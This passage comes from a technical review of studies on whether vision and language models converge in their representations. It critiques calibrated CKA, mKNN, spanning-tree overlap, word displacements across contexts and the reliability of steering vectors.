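Calibration weakened the trend in CKA, but all 204 pairs remained significantly similar under both CKA and mKNN, most with the smallest p-value that 500 shuffles can produce. Convergence means that similarity increases with capability, so two groups of models can be similar without converging.

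The results for video were similar. Gröger and colleagues compared the language models with four sizes of VideoMAE, a video model, using 1,024 videos with text descriptions. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with the language models' capability. mKNN rose clearly with capability for the two larger video models but stayed low for the two smaller ones.

### Whether a correlation of 0.45 is a trend

Gröger and colleagues say calibrated CKA does not increase systematically with model size, although its correlation with capability is still 0.45. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for 20% of the variance in the scores, compared with 74% for a correlation of 0.86.

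The 204 pairs are not independent, because they involve only 12 language models, each paired with 17 vision models. If they were independent, a correlation of 0.45 would be overwhelming evidence of a trend. With 12 independent observations, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.17 to 0.81, and the p-value would be about 0.14. This second calculation is also inexact, because 17 comparisons per language model give a more precise estimate of its alignment than one would, and language models from the same family are not independent. The evidence seems compatible both with no trend and with one almost as strong as the original.

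The RV coefficient is another sign of this uncertainty. It equals linear CKA on centred data, yet its calibrated correlation is 0.31 on the 48 pairs, compared with 0.45 for linear CKA on all 204. The choice of vision models alone can apparently change the correlation by 0.14.

### How calibration changes a trend

Subtracting the same threshold from every score and dividing the results by the same number does not change their correlation with capability. Calibration does nearly this to mKNN scores, because their chance level is about 0.01 for every pair. The mKNN trend survived calibration because width had not inflated it.

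For linear CKA, the threshold rises with width, and more capable models are usually wider. Calibration can therefore remove a false trend, but it can also hide a real one, because the threshold for a maximum over layer pairs depends mostly on the pairs with the highest chance levels. The next table gives an example with invented numbers for a small and a large language model, each compared with the same vision model.

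| | Small model | Large model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CKA of the most similar layer pair | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Chance level of that layer pair | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Threshold for the maximum over all layer pairs | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Calibrated maximum | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Same CKA corrected for its own pair's chance level | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In the LLaMA-1 family, Shi and colleagues found that the larger model was more similar to the vision model before calibration, but its calibrated maximum was lower.

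Debiased CKA should avoid the problem because its chance level does not depend on the layers. Its correlation with capability was 0.65 before calibration, which suggests that part of the trend in global similarity is real.

The correlation's drop from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration is hard to explain. With 1,024 inputs, chance scores vary so little that even the threshold for a maximum over many layer pairs should be only about 0.01 or 0.02. A threshold that small could remove the correlation only if the raw scores were very small or differed very little. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, calibration hardly changed the trend for this measure. This entry in the table looks like the strongest evidence against global convergence, but it needs an independent check.

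### The Aristotelian hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues concluded that capable networks are converging to shared local neighbourhood relationships. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one. Two networks that match in all their distances also match in their neighbours, but they can have the same neighbours even if their distances differ.

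That argument applies only to a perfect match. When two layers are only moderately related, CKA can be well above chance while mKNN is barely above it. Global structure could therefore partly converge without neighbourhoods noticeably converging.

The hypothesis is about which inputs are neighbours, not how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues based this distinction on RBF CKA scores at different bandwidths. At the narrowest, 0.1, the raw scores were close to 1, but the calibrated scores were about 0 and most were not significant. The researchers inferred that the same inputs are neighbours across the models, but the distances between them differ.

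This evidence is weak, because a kernel that is too narrow gives any two networks a raw score close to 1, whether or not their distances agree. If two inputs are 0.5 apart, a kernel with a bandwidth of 0.1 gives them a similarity of 0.000004. At a bandwidth of 0.5, alignment was significant and rose with model size, then levelled off and fell slightly.

### Separating scale from distance

In September 2026, You and colleagues argued that mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN) differs from CKA in two ways. It is local rather than global, and it depends only on which inputs are related, not on the numerical similarities between them. If mKNN shows a trend and CKA does not, either difference could be the reason.

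They therefore used four measures, which vary the scale and the role of distance separately:

| | Which inputs are related | How far apart they are |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Local** | mKNN | mKNN, weighted by agreement in distance |
| **Global** | Spanning-tree overlap | Spanning-tree overlap, weighted by agreement in distance |

A minimum spanning tree connects all the inputs with the smallest possible total length of links. One way to build it is to sort all pairs of inputs from closest to farthest, then link each pair in turn unless earlier links already connect them. With n inputs, each tree has n − 1 links, and the overlap between two networks is the share of these links that their trees have in common.

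Suppose a network places four inputs on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7. Its tree links input 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 4. If a second network places them at 0, 1, 3 and −5, input 4 links to input 1 instead, so the overlap is 2/3. If it places input 4 at 100, the overlap is 1, because the links are the same even though the distances differ. The chance level for unrelated trees is 2/n, or about 0.002 for 1,024 inputs, regardless of the networks' widths.

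You and colleagues used the same 1,024 image–text pairs and the same 204 model pairs as Gröger and colleagues, and again calibrated the maximum over layers. Spanning-tree overlap was significant for all 204 model pairs and generally rose with the size of both models. The overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968 with mKNN. They concluded that the models' convergence on which inputs are related extends to the global scale.

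However, spanning-tree overlap is partly a local measure. Ignoring ties, the tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and at most two inputs can share such a link. At least 512 of the tree's 1,023 links therefore join an input to its nearest neighbour, which may explain much of the correlation with mKNN.

The overlap can also be high when two networks arrange groups of inputs very differently. If 1,024 inputs form 64 well-separated clusters of 16 inputs each, then 960 links lie within clusters and only 63 join one cluster to another. Two networks could disagree about all 63 and still have an overlap of 0.94. You and colleagues acknowledge that individual links may be short, and they use "global" to mean that the links together connect every input. A stricter test of global convergence would remove the nearest-neighbour links and check whether the trend remains.

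### Requiring distances to agree

To add distance, You and colleagues keep the same links or neighbours but give each shared one a weight:

weight = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

D₁ and D₂ are the distances between the two inputs in each network, divided by the 90th percentile of that network's distances. The weight is 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and falls as they differ, faster when τ is smaller. The table shows the weight for a 10% mismatch and the average calibrated score as a percentage of the score without weights.

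| τ | Weight for a 10% mismatch | Local score retained | Global score retained | Local pairs significant | Global pairs significant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.001 | about 0 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 100% | 85.3% |
| 0.0001 | about 0 | 0.08% | 0.2% | 89.7% | 40.2% |

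The local and global scores fall at almost the same rate until τ is very small. Results were similar with cosine similarity instead of distance, with other distance scalings, and with distances adjusted for the local shape of the data. They were also similar for 143 pairs of visual and language models tested on videos with text.

Some decline is inevitable, because a smaller τ lowers the score of every imperfect match. We can estimate the size of the mismatches from the local scores. If the absolute differences in log distance follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.17, the fraction of the score retained should be 1/(1 + 0.17/τ). This gives 85%, 37% and 5.6% for the first three rows, very close to the observed values. The decline is therefore roughly what we would expect if shared neighbours differed in distance by about 15–20%.

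How large that difference is depends on how much distances between neighbours vary. If they vary little, the distances in two unrelated networks might agree just as well. Shuffling the inputs does not test this, because it removes most of the shared neighbours along with any agreement in distance. A weighted score can therefore be significant just because two networks share more neighbours than expected by chance. One could instead keep the shared neighbours fixed and shuffle only their distances. Comparing pairs of vision models in the same way would show how closely distances agree within one modality.

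The trend with model size is more informative than the decline itself. You and colleagues calculated rank correlations between model size and calibrated score within each family, then averaged them:

| Models that vary in size | Scale | No weights | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | Local | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Language | Global | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
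| Vision | Local | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Vision | Global | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.17 |

Multiplying every score by the same factor would not change these correlations, so the inevitable decline cannot by itself explain why they fall. In all four rows, the drop from τ = 1 to τ = 0.0001 was significant after correction for multiple tests.

The last column is probably mostly noise. Even at an mKNN of 0.16, two models share only about 1,600 of their 10,240 neighbours, and 0.08% of that score amounts to about one perfect match. But at τ = 0.1, when the scores still reflected hundreds of matches, the correlation had already fallen by about half or more for language models, while most of the trend remained for vision models. Requiring close agreement in distance therefore weakens the trend of convergence with model size much more clearly for language models than for vision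 models.

You et al. make a good case that the contrast between mKNN and CKA doesn't by itself show that only local structure converges. Their results are weaker evidence that global structure does converge, because so many of the links in a spanning tree are local.

### How local ten neighbours are

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether the original mKNN results show local agreement. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are about 1% of them. If there are only a few pictures of cars, two models may agree on the neighbours of a car because nothing else is similar. With millions of inputs, the models' neighbours can differ, because a vision model can find cars in the same pose while a language model finds captions about the same make of car.

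One experiment with DINOv2 and a version of OpenLLaMA kept the query images and captions the same but used larger collections to find their neighbours. The mKNN for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 inputs to 0.008 with 15 million. A larger collection makes the test stricter for any two models, but mKNN stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 for pairs that used the same kind of data, such as two vision models. Agreement between vision and language was stable when the number of neighbours stayed at 1% of the collection.

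The trend with language-model capability also depended on the number of neighbours. With a million inputs, it disappeared for ten neighbours and returned for 10,000. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but not fine detail, so the "local" agreement that survives calibration is coarse.

Short captions could be part of the reason, since a language model can't represent a car's pose if the caption doesn't mention it. Huh and colleagues had found that more detailed captions improved alignment. Koepke and colleagues tested this with ImageNet photographs and captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions helped, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

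With these captions, the CKA between vision and language models reached 83% to 92% of the value for pairs of vision models. RSA, which is based on the rank order of the distances, reached only 51% to 58%. RSA was highest, at 0.75, when Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest patterns in each representation, and it fell to 0.55 when they included the rest.

These results can be consistent with those of Gröger and colleagues, even though that study found stronger evidence of convergence with mKNN than with CKA. It examined whether similarity rises with capability, whereas the ImageNet comparison measured how high similarity is. CKA can be high without rising with capability if even the weaker models already represent the main categories in the same way.

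### Whether the trend continues

All the language models in the 204 pairs date from 2023 or earlier. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including much newer ones, on the original 1,024 inputs. They fitted a line to the older models' mKNN with DINOv2 and used it to predict the scores of models that outperformed Llama-3-70B on at least one benchmark.

When capability was measured by four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the trend line predicted the new scores less accurately than their average would have. The trend partly continued when capability was measured by next-word prediction or by HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The line accounted for 49% of the variance with next-word prediction and 30% with HellaSwag.

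Alignment with DINOv2 seems to have levelled off as language models improved at reasoning. The same happened with all four sizes of DINOv2, but the study did not test vision and language models that improved together, which is the case that matters most for the Platonic hypothesis. A fixed vision model may limit how much alignment is possible.

### What would count as the same representation

Whether models are converging also depends on which differences between representations we ignore. Yao and colleagues argue that the Platonic hypothesis can't be assessed until its proponents specify which ones to ignore. If we ignore all differences that an invertible linear map can remove, agreement is almost trivial whenever layers have more units than there are inputs, as Kornblith and colleagues proved. If all distances must match exactly, models with different widths and training objectives are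 unlikely to agree. CKA and mKNN lie between these extremes, since both ignore rotation and uniform scaling, but choosing a measure then also determines what the hypothesis means.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (June 2026) similarly describes the claim as convergence "up to some transform" and notes several ways to formalise it. Huh and colleagues' idealised argument is more specific, because it predicts the same Gram matrix up to a constant. CKA is a fair test of that version if the images and captions contain the same information. Neither Wikipedia captions nor long descriptions of photographs meet that condition, so a CKA below 1 does not refute the argument. A flat trend would count against the broader prediction that alignment keeps increasing with capability.

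*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across different kinds of data but finds the Platonic explanation unclear. In the idealised argument, the underlying reality is a probability distribution over events. The paper argues that representations cannot converge to a distribution, because a distribution is not a representation.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose an activation pattern occurs for dogs and also for foxes that look like dogs. The pattern might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or represent anything that looks like a dog and always be right. Correlations between activations cannot show which interpretation is correct, and neither can finding the same pattern in a second network. The paper suggests studying how a system uses its representations in tasks.

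## Whether language models shift concepts in the same way

Comparisons of vision and language models test whether two networks represent the same inputs similarly. In July 2026, Hu and colleagues went further and asked whether a word's representation changes in the same way in different language models when its context changes. They used debiased CKA, Grassmann distance and permutation calibration together.

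### The displacement of a word

The question grew out of *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026), a study in which four language models processed sentences that used the numbers 1 to 9 for different tasks, such as counting apples or naming a prime. The numbers kept nearly the same arrangement relative to one another in every task. After the best rotation and rescaling, the average mismatch between tasks was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 for shuffled numbers. But the activations themselves moved between tasks. In a mathematical version of Qwen2.5, the main directions of activation in one task usually accounted for less than 20% of the variance in another.

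The July study measures this kind of movement for about 1,000 English words. Hu and colleagues put each word into a neutral prompt and five other types of prompt, including ones about perception and feelings. A word's displacement is its activation in one of the other prompts minus its activation in the neutral prompt. If the activation is (3, 1) in the neutral prompt and (5, 0) in the perception prompt, the displacement is (2, −1). For each model, layer and prompt type, the displacements form a table with one row per word and one column per unit. This table replaces the representation matrix.

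The 23 models are base models, trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. They come from six families: Qwen2.5, Llama, DeepSeek, Mistral, Gemma and Pythia. Hu and colleagues examined layers at 25%, 50% and 75% of each model's depth and calibrated the similarity scores with 200 shuffles of the words.

### What each measure adds

When applied to displacements, CKA is high if words that move in similar ways in one model also do so in the other. Grassmann distance is small if the two models' leading patterns of movement closely match, regardless of how strong those patterns are.

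These patterns are contrasts among words, not directions in which activations move. Suppose that replacing a neutral prompt with one about perception produces these displacements:

| Word | Model G | Model H |
| --- | --- | --- |
| carpet | (2, 0) | (0, 0, 3) |
| canvas | (2, 0) | (0, 0, 3) |
| hope | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| doubt | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

After centring, each model has a single pattern, which contrasts "carpet" and "canvas" with "hope" and "doubt". The movement is in the first unit of Model G and the third unit of Model H, and these units have no known connection. CKA is still 1 and the Grassmann distance is still 0.

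Neither score would change if "hope" and "doubt" moved by 3 in Model H and the other two words moved by 1, because reversing the sign of a pattern affects neither measure. High alignment therefore means that two models group words the same way by how they shift, but the words that shift furthest may differ.

Calibration matters much more for Grassmann distance than for debiased CKA. Chance CKA scores for 1,000 words are so close to 0 that the formula from Shi and colleagues would change a score of 0.500 to about 0.499. For CKA, the shuffles mainly provide a p-value.

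### Alignment with the most capable model

Hu and colleagues compared every model's displacements with those of Qwen2.5-32B, which was the largest model in the study and had the highest score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They then correlated the other models' alignment to Qwen2.5-32B with their MMLU scores and sizes. For Grassmann distance, they measured alignment by how far the distance fell below its shuffled threshold.

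| Alignment with Qwen2.5-32B | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | 0.779 | 0.314 (not significant) |
| Grassmann margin | 0.808 | 0.665 |

More capable models therefore shifted words more as Qwen2.5-32B did. The two measures agree about capability but not about size.

### Predicting held-out words

Another test measured whether displacements in one model (the source) help to predict those in a second (the target), for words held out from the calculation. The source model supplies weights that relate each held-out word to the training words. The predicted displacement is the sum of the training words' displacements in the target model, each multiplied by its weight.

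Suppose the source model gives "violin" a weight of 0.7 on "guitar" and 0.3 on "drum". If the displacements in the target model are (2, 0) for "guitar" and (0, 1) for "drum", the predicted displacement for "violin" is (1.4, 0.3).

Hu and colleagues scored the predictions by the rank correlation between the lengths of the predicted and true displacements, and by the cosine between the two displacements after subtracting the training words' average displacement from both. The subtraction prevents a shift common to all words from making a bad prediction look good. If the true displacement of "violin" is (1.6, 0.2), swapping the two weights gives a prediction of (0.6, 0.7), whose cosine with the true displacement is still 0.74 before the subtraction. Subtracting the average, (1, 0.5), changes the cosine to −1 for the swapped weights, while the correct weights give 1.

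The source was Qwen2.5-7B, and the targets were Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Both scores were positive for all three targets at all three depths, but near zero when the researchers shuffled the weights or replaced the predictions with random noise.

The prediction test partly overlaps with CKA, because if two centred Gram matrices were identical up to scale, weights that reproduced a word's displacement in one model would also reproduce it in the other. But the test adds evidence that the agreement is strong enough to make predictions about new words, which a low p-value cannot show.

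A predicted displacement might not have the right effect on the target model's output. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested this for a related kind of vector. For each word, they found the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many contexts. They fitted a rotation between two models' vectors using 6,000 words, then rotated the first model's vectors for 300 other words and added the results to the second model's activations.

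The rotated vectors changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words much as the second model's own vectors did. The rank correlation was 0.78 in middle layers and 0.72 in late ones, and no higher than zero when the researchers shuffled the words before fitting. So models from different families can share structure that affects their outputs. Because these vectors are averages over contexts, however, the experiment does not test whether a change of context has the same effect in both models.

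### Scrambled contexts and static word vectors

Hu and colleagues also compared the words' representations without subtracting the neutral prompt. At matching depths, CKA was above 0.7 for most pairs of models, with a modest drop near the final layers. Murphy and Brostow found a similar value, 0.76, for late-layer activations in models from different families.

Such agreement might come from the words and their positions alone. As a control, Hu and colleagues randomly shuffled the words across six prompt templates, which kept the tokens but destroyed the prompts' meaning. They also measured CKA between the language models and two sets of static word vectors, Word2Vec and GloVe.

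Alignment between language models was higher in real contexts than in any of these controls. The reported effect sizes imply that a randomly chosen real-context score would exceed a randomly chosen control score at least 91% of the time. The gap between real and scrambled contexts widened in deeper layers. The p-values, all below 0.0001, are less informative because the test treats scores that share models and words as independent.

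When Murphy and Brostow removed the part of their vectors' relational structure that GloVe and word co-occurrence could explain, late-layer CKA between language models fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. This is a more direct test than measuring CKA between the models and GloVe, because a low value there does not show how much of the models' agreement with each other comes from relations that GloVe also contains.

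A more serious limitation is that the controls apply to representations, not displacements. For example, a prompt might suit nouns better than adjectives, and so move the two groups differently from each other in a similar way across models. This agreement would still appear real after calibration, and the prediction test could succeed because of it. Measuring displacements from the neutral prompt to a scrambled one would show how much of the shared movement depends on the prompt's meaning.

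### A shared direction and steering

Researchers often try to control a language model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, a method called steering. Hu and colleagues argue that their results complicate this practice because context shifts each word's representation differently, so no single steering vector can describe a change of context. When they scaled these shifts to the same length in four models and applied principal component analysis, the strongest component accounted for only 7.3% to 14.6% of the variance.

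This percentage understates how much the displacements have in common. Principal components describe variation around the average, so they leave out the average displacement, which is the natural choice for a steering vector. If a prompt moved every word by nearly the same amount in the same direction, with small random differences in 100 other directions, one vector would describe the change almost perfectly, even though the strongest component would account for only a few per cent of the variance.

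A more relevant statistic from the same study is the mean squared angle between the displacements and their average direction. It was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, which corresponds to typical angles of 38 to 50 degrees. For 1,000 random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, the typical angle to their average would be about 88 degrees. A displacement at 38 degrees has 62% of its squared length along the average direction, and one at 50 degrees has 41%. The conclusion that context does more than add one vector is correct, but a single vector still captures roughly half of a typical displacement's squared length.

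Experiments on steering suggest that this angle matters in practice. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each behaviour, they built a steering vector by averaging, over many questions, the difference in activations between an answer that showed the behaviour and one that did not. Steering worked on average, but it moved the model's preference the wrong way for about a third of the test questions, with a range of 3% to 50% across behaviours. It was more reliable when the differences for individual questions had a high cosine similarity with their average.

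Braun and colleagues also found that vectors trained on differently written prompts steered about equally well, even when their cosine similarity was as low as 0.07. So a behaviour may not have one correct direction. Braun (2026) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that adding one vector is too simple for behaviours that a model does not represent linearly.

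These results are consistent with Hu and colleagues' concern, but behaviours such as honesty differ from the contexts of single words. To connect the two, one could steer with the average displacement and check whether steering fails most often for words whose own displacements point in other directions.

### How firm the link with capability is

The correlations with MMLU include only 16 models, because the study has no MMLU scores for the six Pythia models and uses Qwen2.5-32B as the reference. If these models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would be about 0.46 to 0.92 for CKA and 0.52 to 0.93 for the Grassmann margin. A positive relationship is likely, but its strength is uncertain.

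The evidence that capability matters more than size is weaker. Even with all 22 other models, the interval for the margin's correlation with size would be 0.34 to 0.85, which overlaps heavily with the interval for MMLU. Most of the evidence for a difference between capability and size therefore comes from CKA. A fair comparison would also use the same 16 models for both correlations.

In practice the models are not independent. For example, the three Ministral models are all pruned and distilled versions of one larger Mistral model. Calibration does not solve this problem, because shuffling words tests whether two particular models are related, not whether a trend would hold in other models. The prediction test does not solve it either, because it has only three target models.

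Five of the 16 models belong to the same family as the reference, Qwen2.5-32B, and probably resemble it partly because they were trained similarly, regardless of their capability. This probably does not explain the correlation with MMLU, since the five have an average score of 65.6 and the other models 64.7. But the five are smaller, with an average of 5.2 billion parameters compared with 9.4 billion for the others. If belonging to the family raised similarity to the reference equally for all five, it would weaken the correlation with size and leave the one with MMLU largely intact, which could explain part of the difference between the two. If it raised similarity more for the larger models in the family, it would strengthen both correlations.

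Calibration cannot remove the similarity between models of the same family, because that similarity is real. The prediction test partly addresses the objection, because it uses a Qwen model as the source and non-Qwen models as targets. It shows that shared displacements extend beyond the Qwen family, but it does not test the trend.

Comparing each model with all those from other families would avoid the need for a reference. The 23 models provide 210 such pairs. Murphy and Brostow used this design with 23 base models from five families. Debiased CKA between the models' word vectors rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 after shuffling. CKA also increased with model size up to about 1 billion parameters, then levelled off. If displacements behave similarly, most of Hu and colleagues' models are in the size range where CKA has levelled off, which would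 fit the weak correlation between CKA and size.

Capability is also hard to separate from training data. The table shows five models of similar size from the study.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 | 1.8 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 7 | 2 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 15.6 | 66.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 | 8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 18 | 74.2 |

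The scores rise with the amount of training text, except for Gemma-2-9B, which learned partly from a larger model. Qwen2.5-32B was also trained on 18 trillion tokens. Models with high MMLU scores may therefore resemble Qwen2.5-32B because they learned from similar amounts and kinds of text, rather than because capable models converge on one way of shifting words.

Neither calibration nor the prediction test separates these explanations. The three target models in the prediction test all date from 2024 or later and have MMLU scores between 66.7 and 76.1, so they vary little in capability. The Pythia models would be more useful, because all six were trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. If the larger Pythia models aligned more closely with a model from another family, differences in training data among them could not be the reason. Their accuracy at predicting text could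 replace MMLU as the measure of capability.

### Uncertainty about the Grassmann margin

Hu and colleagues do not adjust the margin for the number of dimensions, p, which they estimate from the data. With 1,000 words, if all the principal angles between two models are 60 degrees, the Grassmann distance is 1.04 below the average chance distance when p is 5 and 1.82 below it when p is 20. If p rises with model size, the margin can rise too, even if the angles stay the same.

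Calibration does not correct this. CKA does not depend on p and has nearly the same correlation with MMLU as the margin, so this problem is unlikely to explain the link with capability. It could explain why the margin correlates with size so much more strongly than CKA does. Dividing each margin by its threshold would help test that explanation.

The estimated dimension may also differ between the two models in a pair, and the study does not state how it handles that case. Under Ye and Lim's two conventions, we either ignore the extra dimensions or count each as an angle of 90 degrees. For subspaces of 8 and 12 dimensions with eight angles of 60 degrees, the distance is about 1.2 below the chance level under the first convention and 0.9 below it under the second. Either works for a significance test as long as the shuffled distances use it too, but the choice could change how the models rank.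 The prediction test avoids the issue because it does not compare subspaces.

The study also does not mention centring the displacements before the singular value decomposition. The average displacement is large in these models, so without centring, a nearly constant pattern would probably bring one principal angle close to 0.

Calibration largely corrects for this. With p = 10 and all other angles at 60 degrees, the gap between the observed and chance distances would be about 1.33 without centring and 1.39 with it. A shift common to all words also cannot produce the prediction test's positive results, because the test subtracts the average displacement before calculating the cosine.
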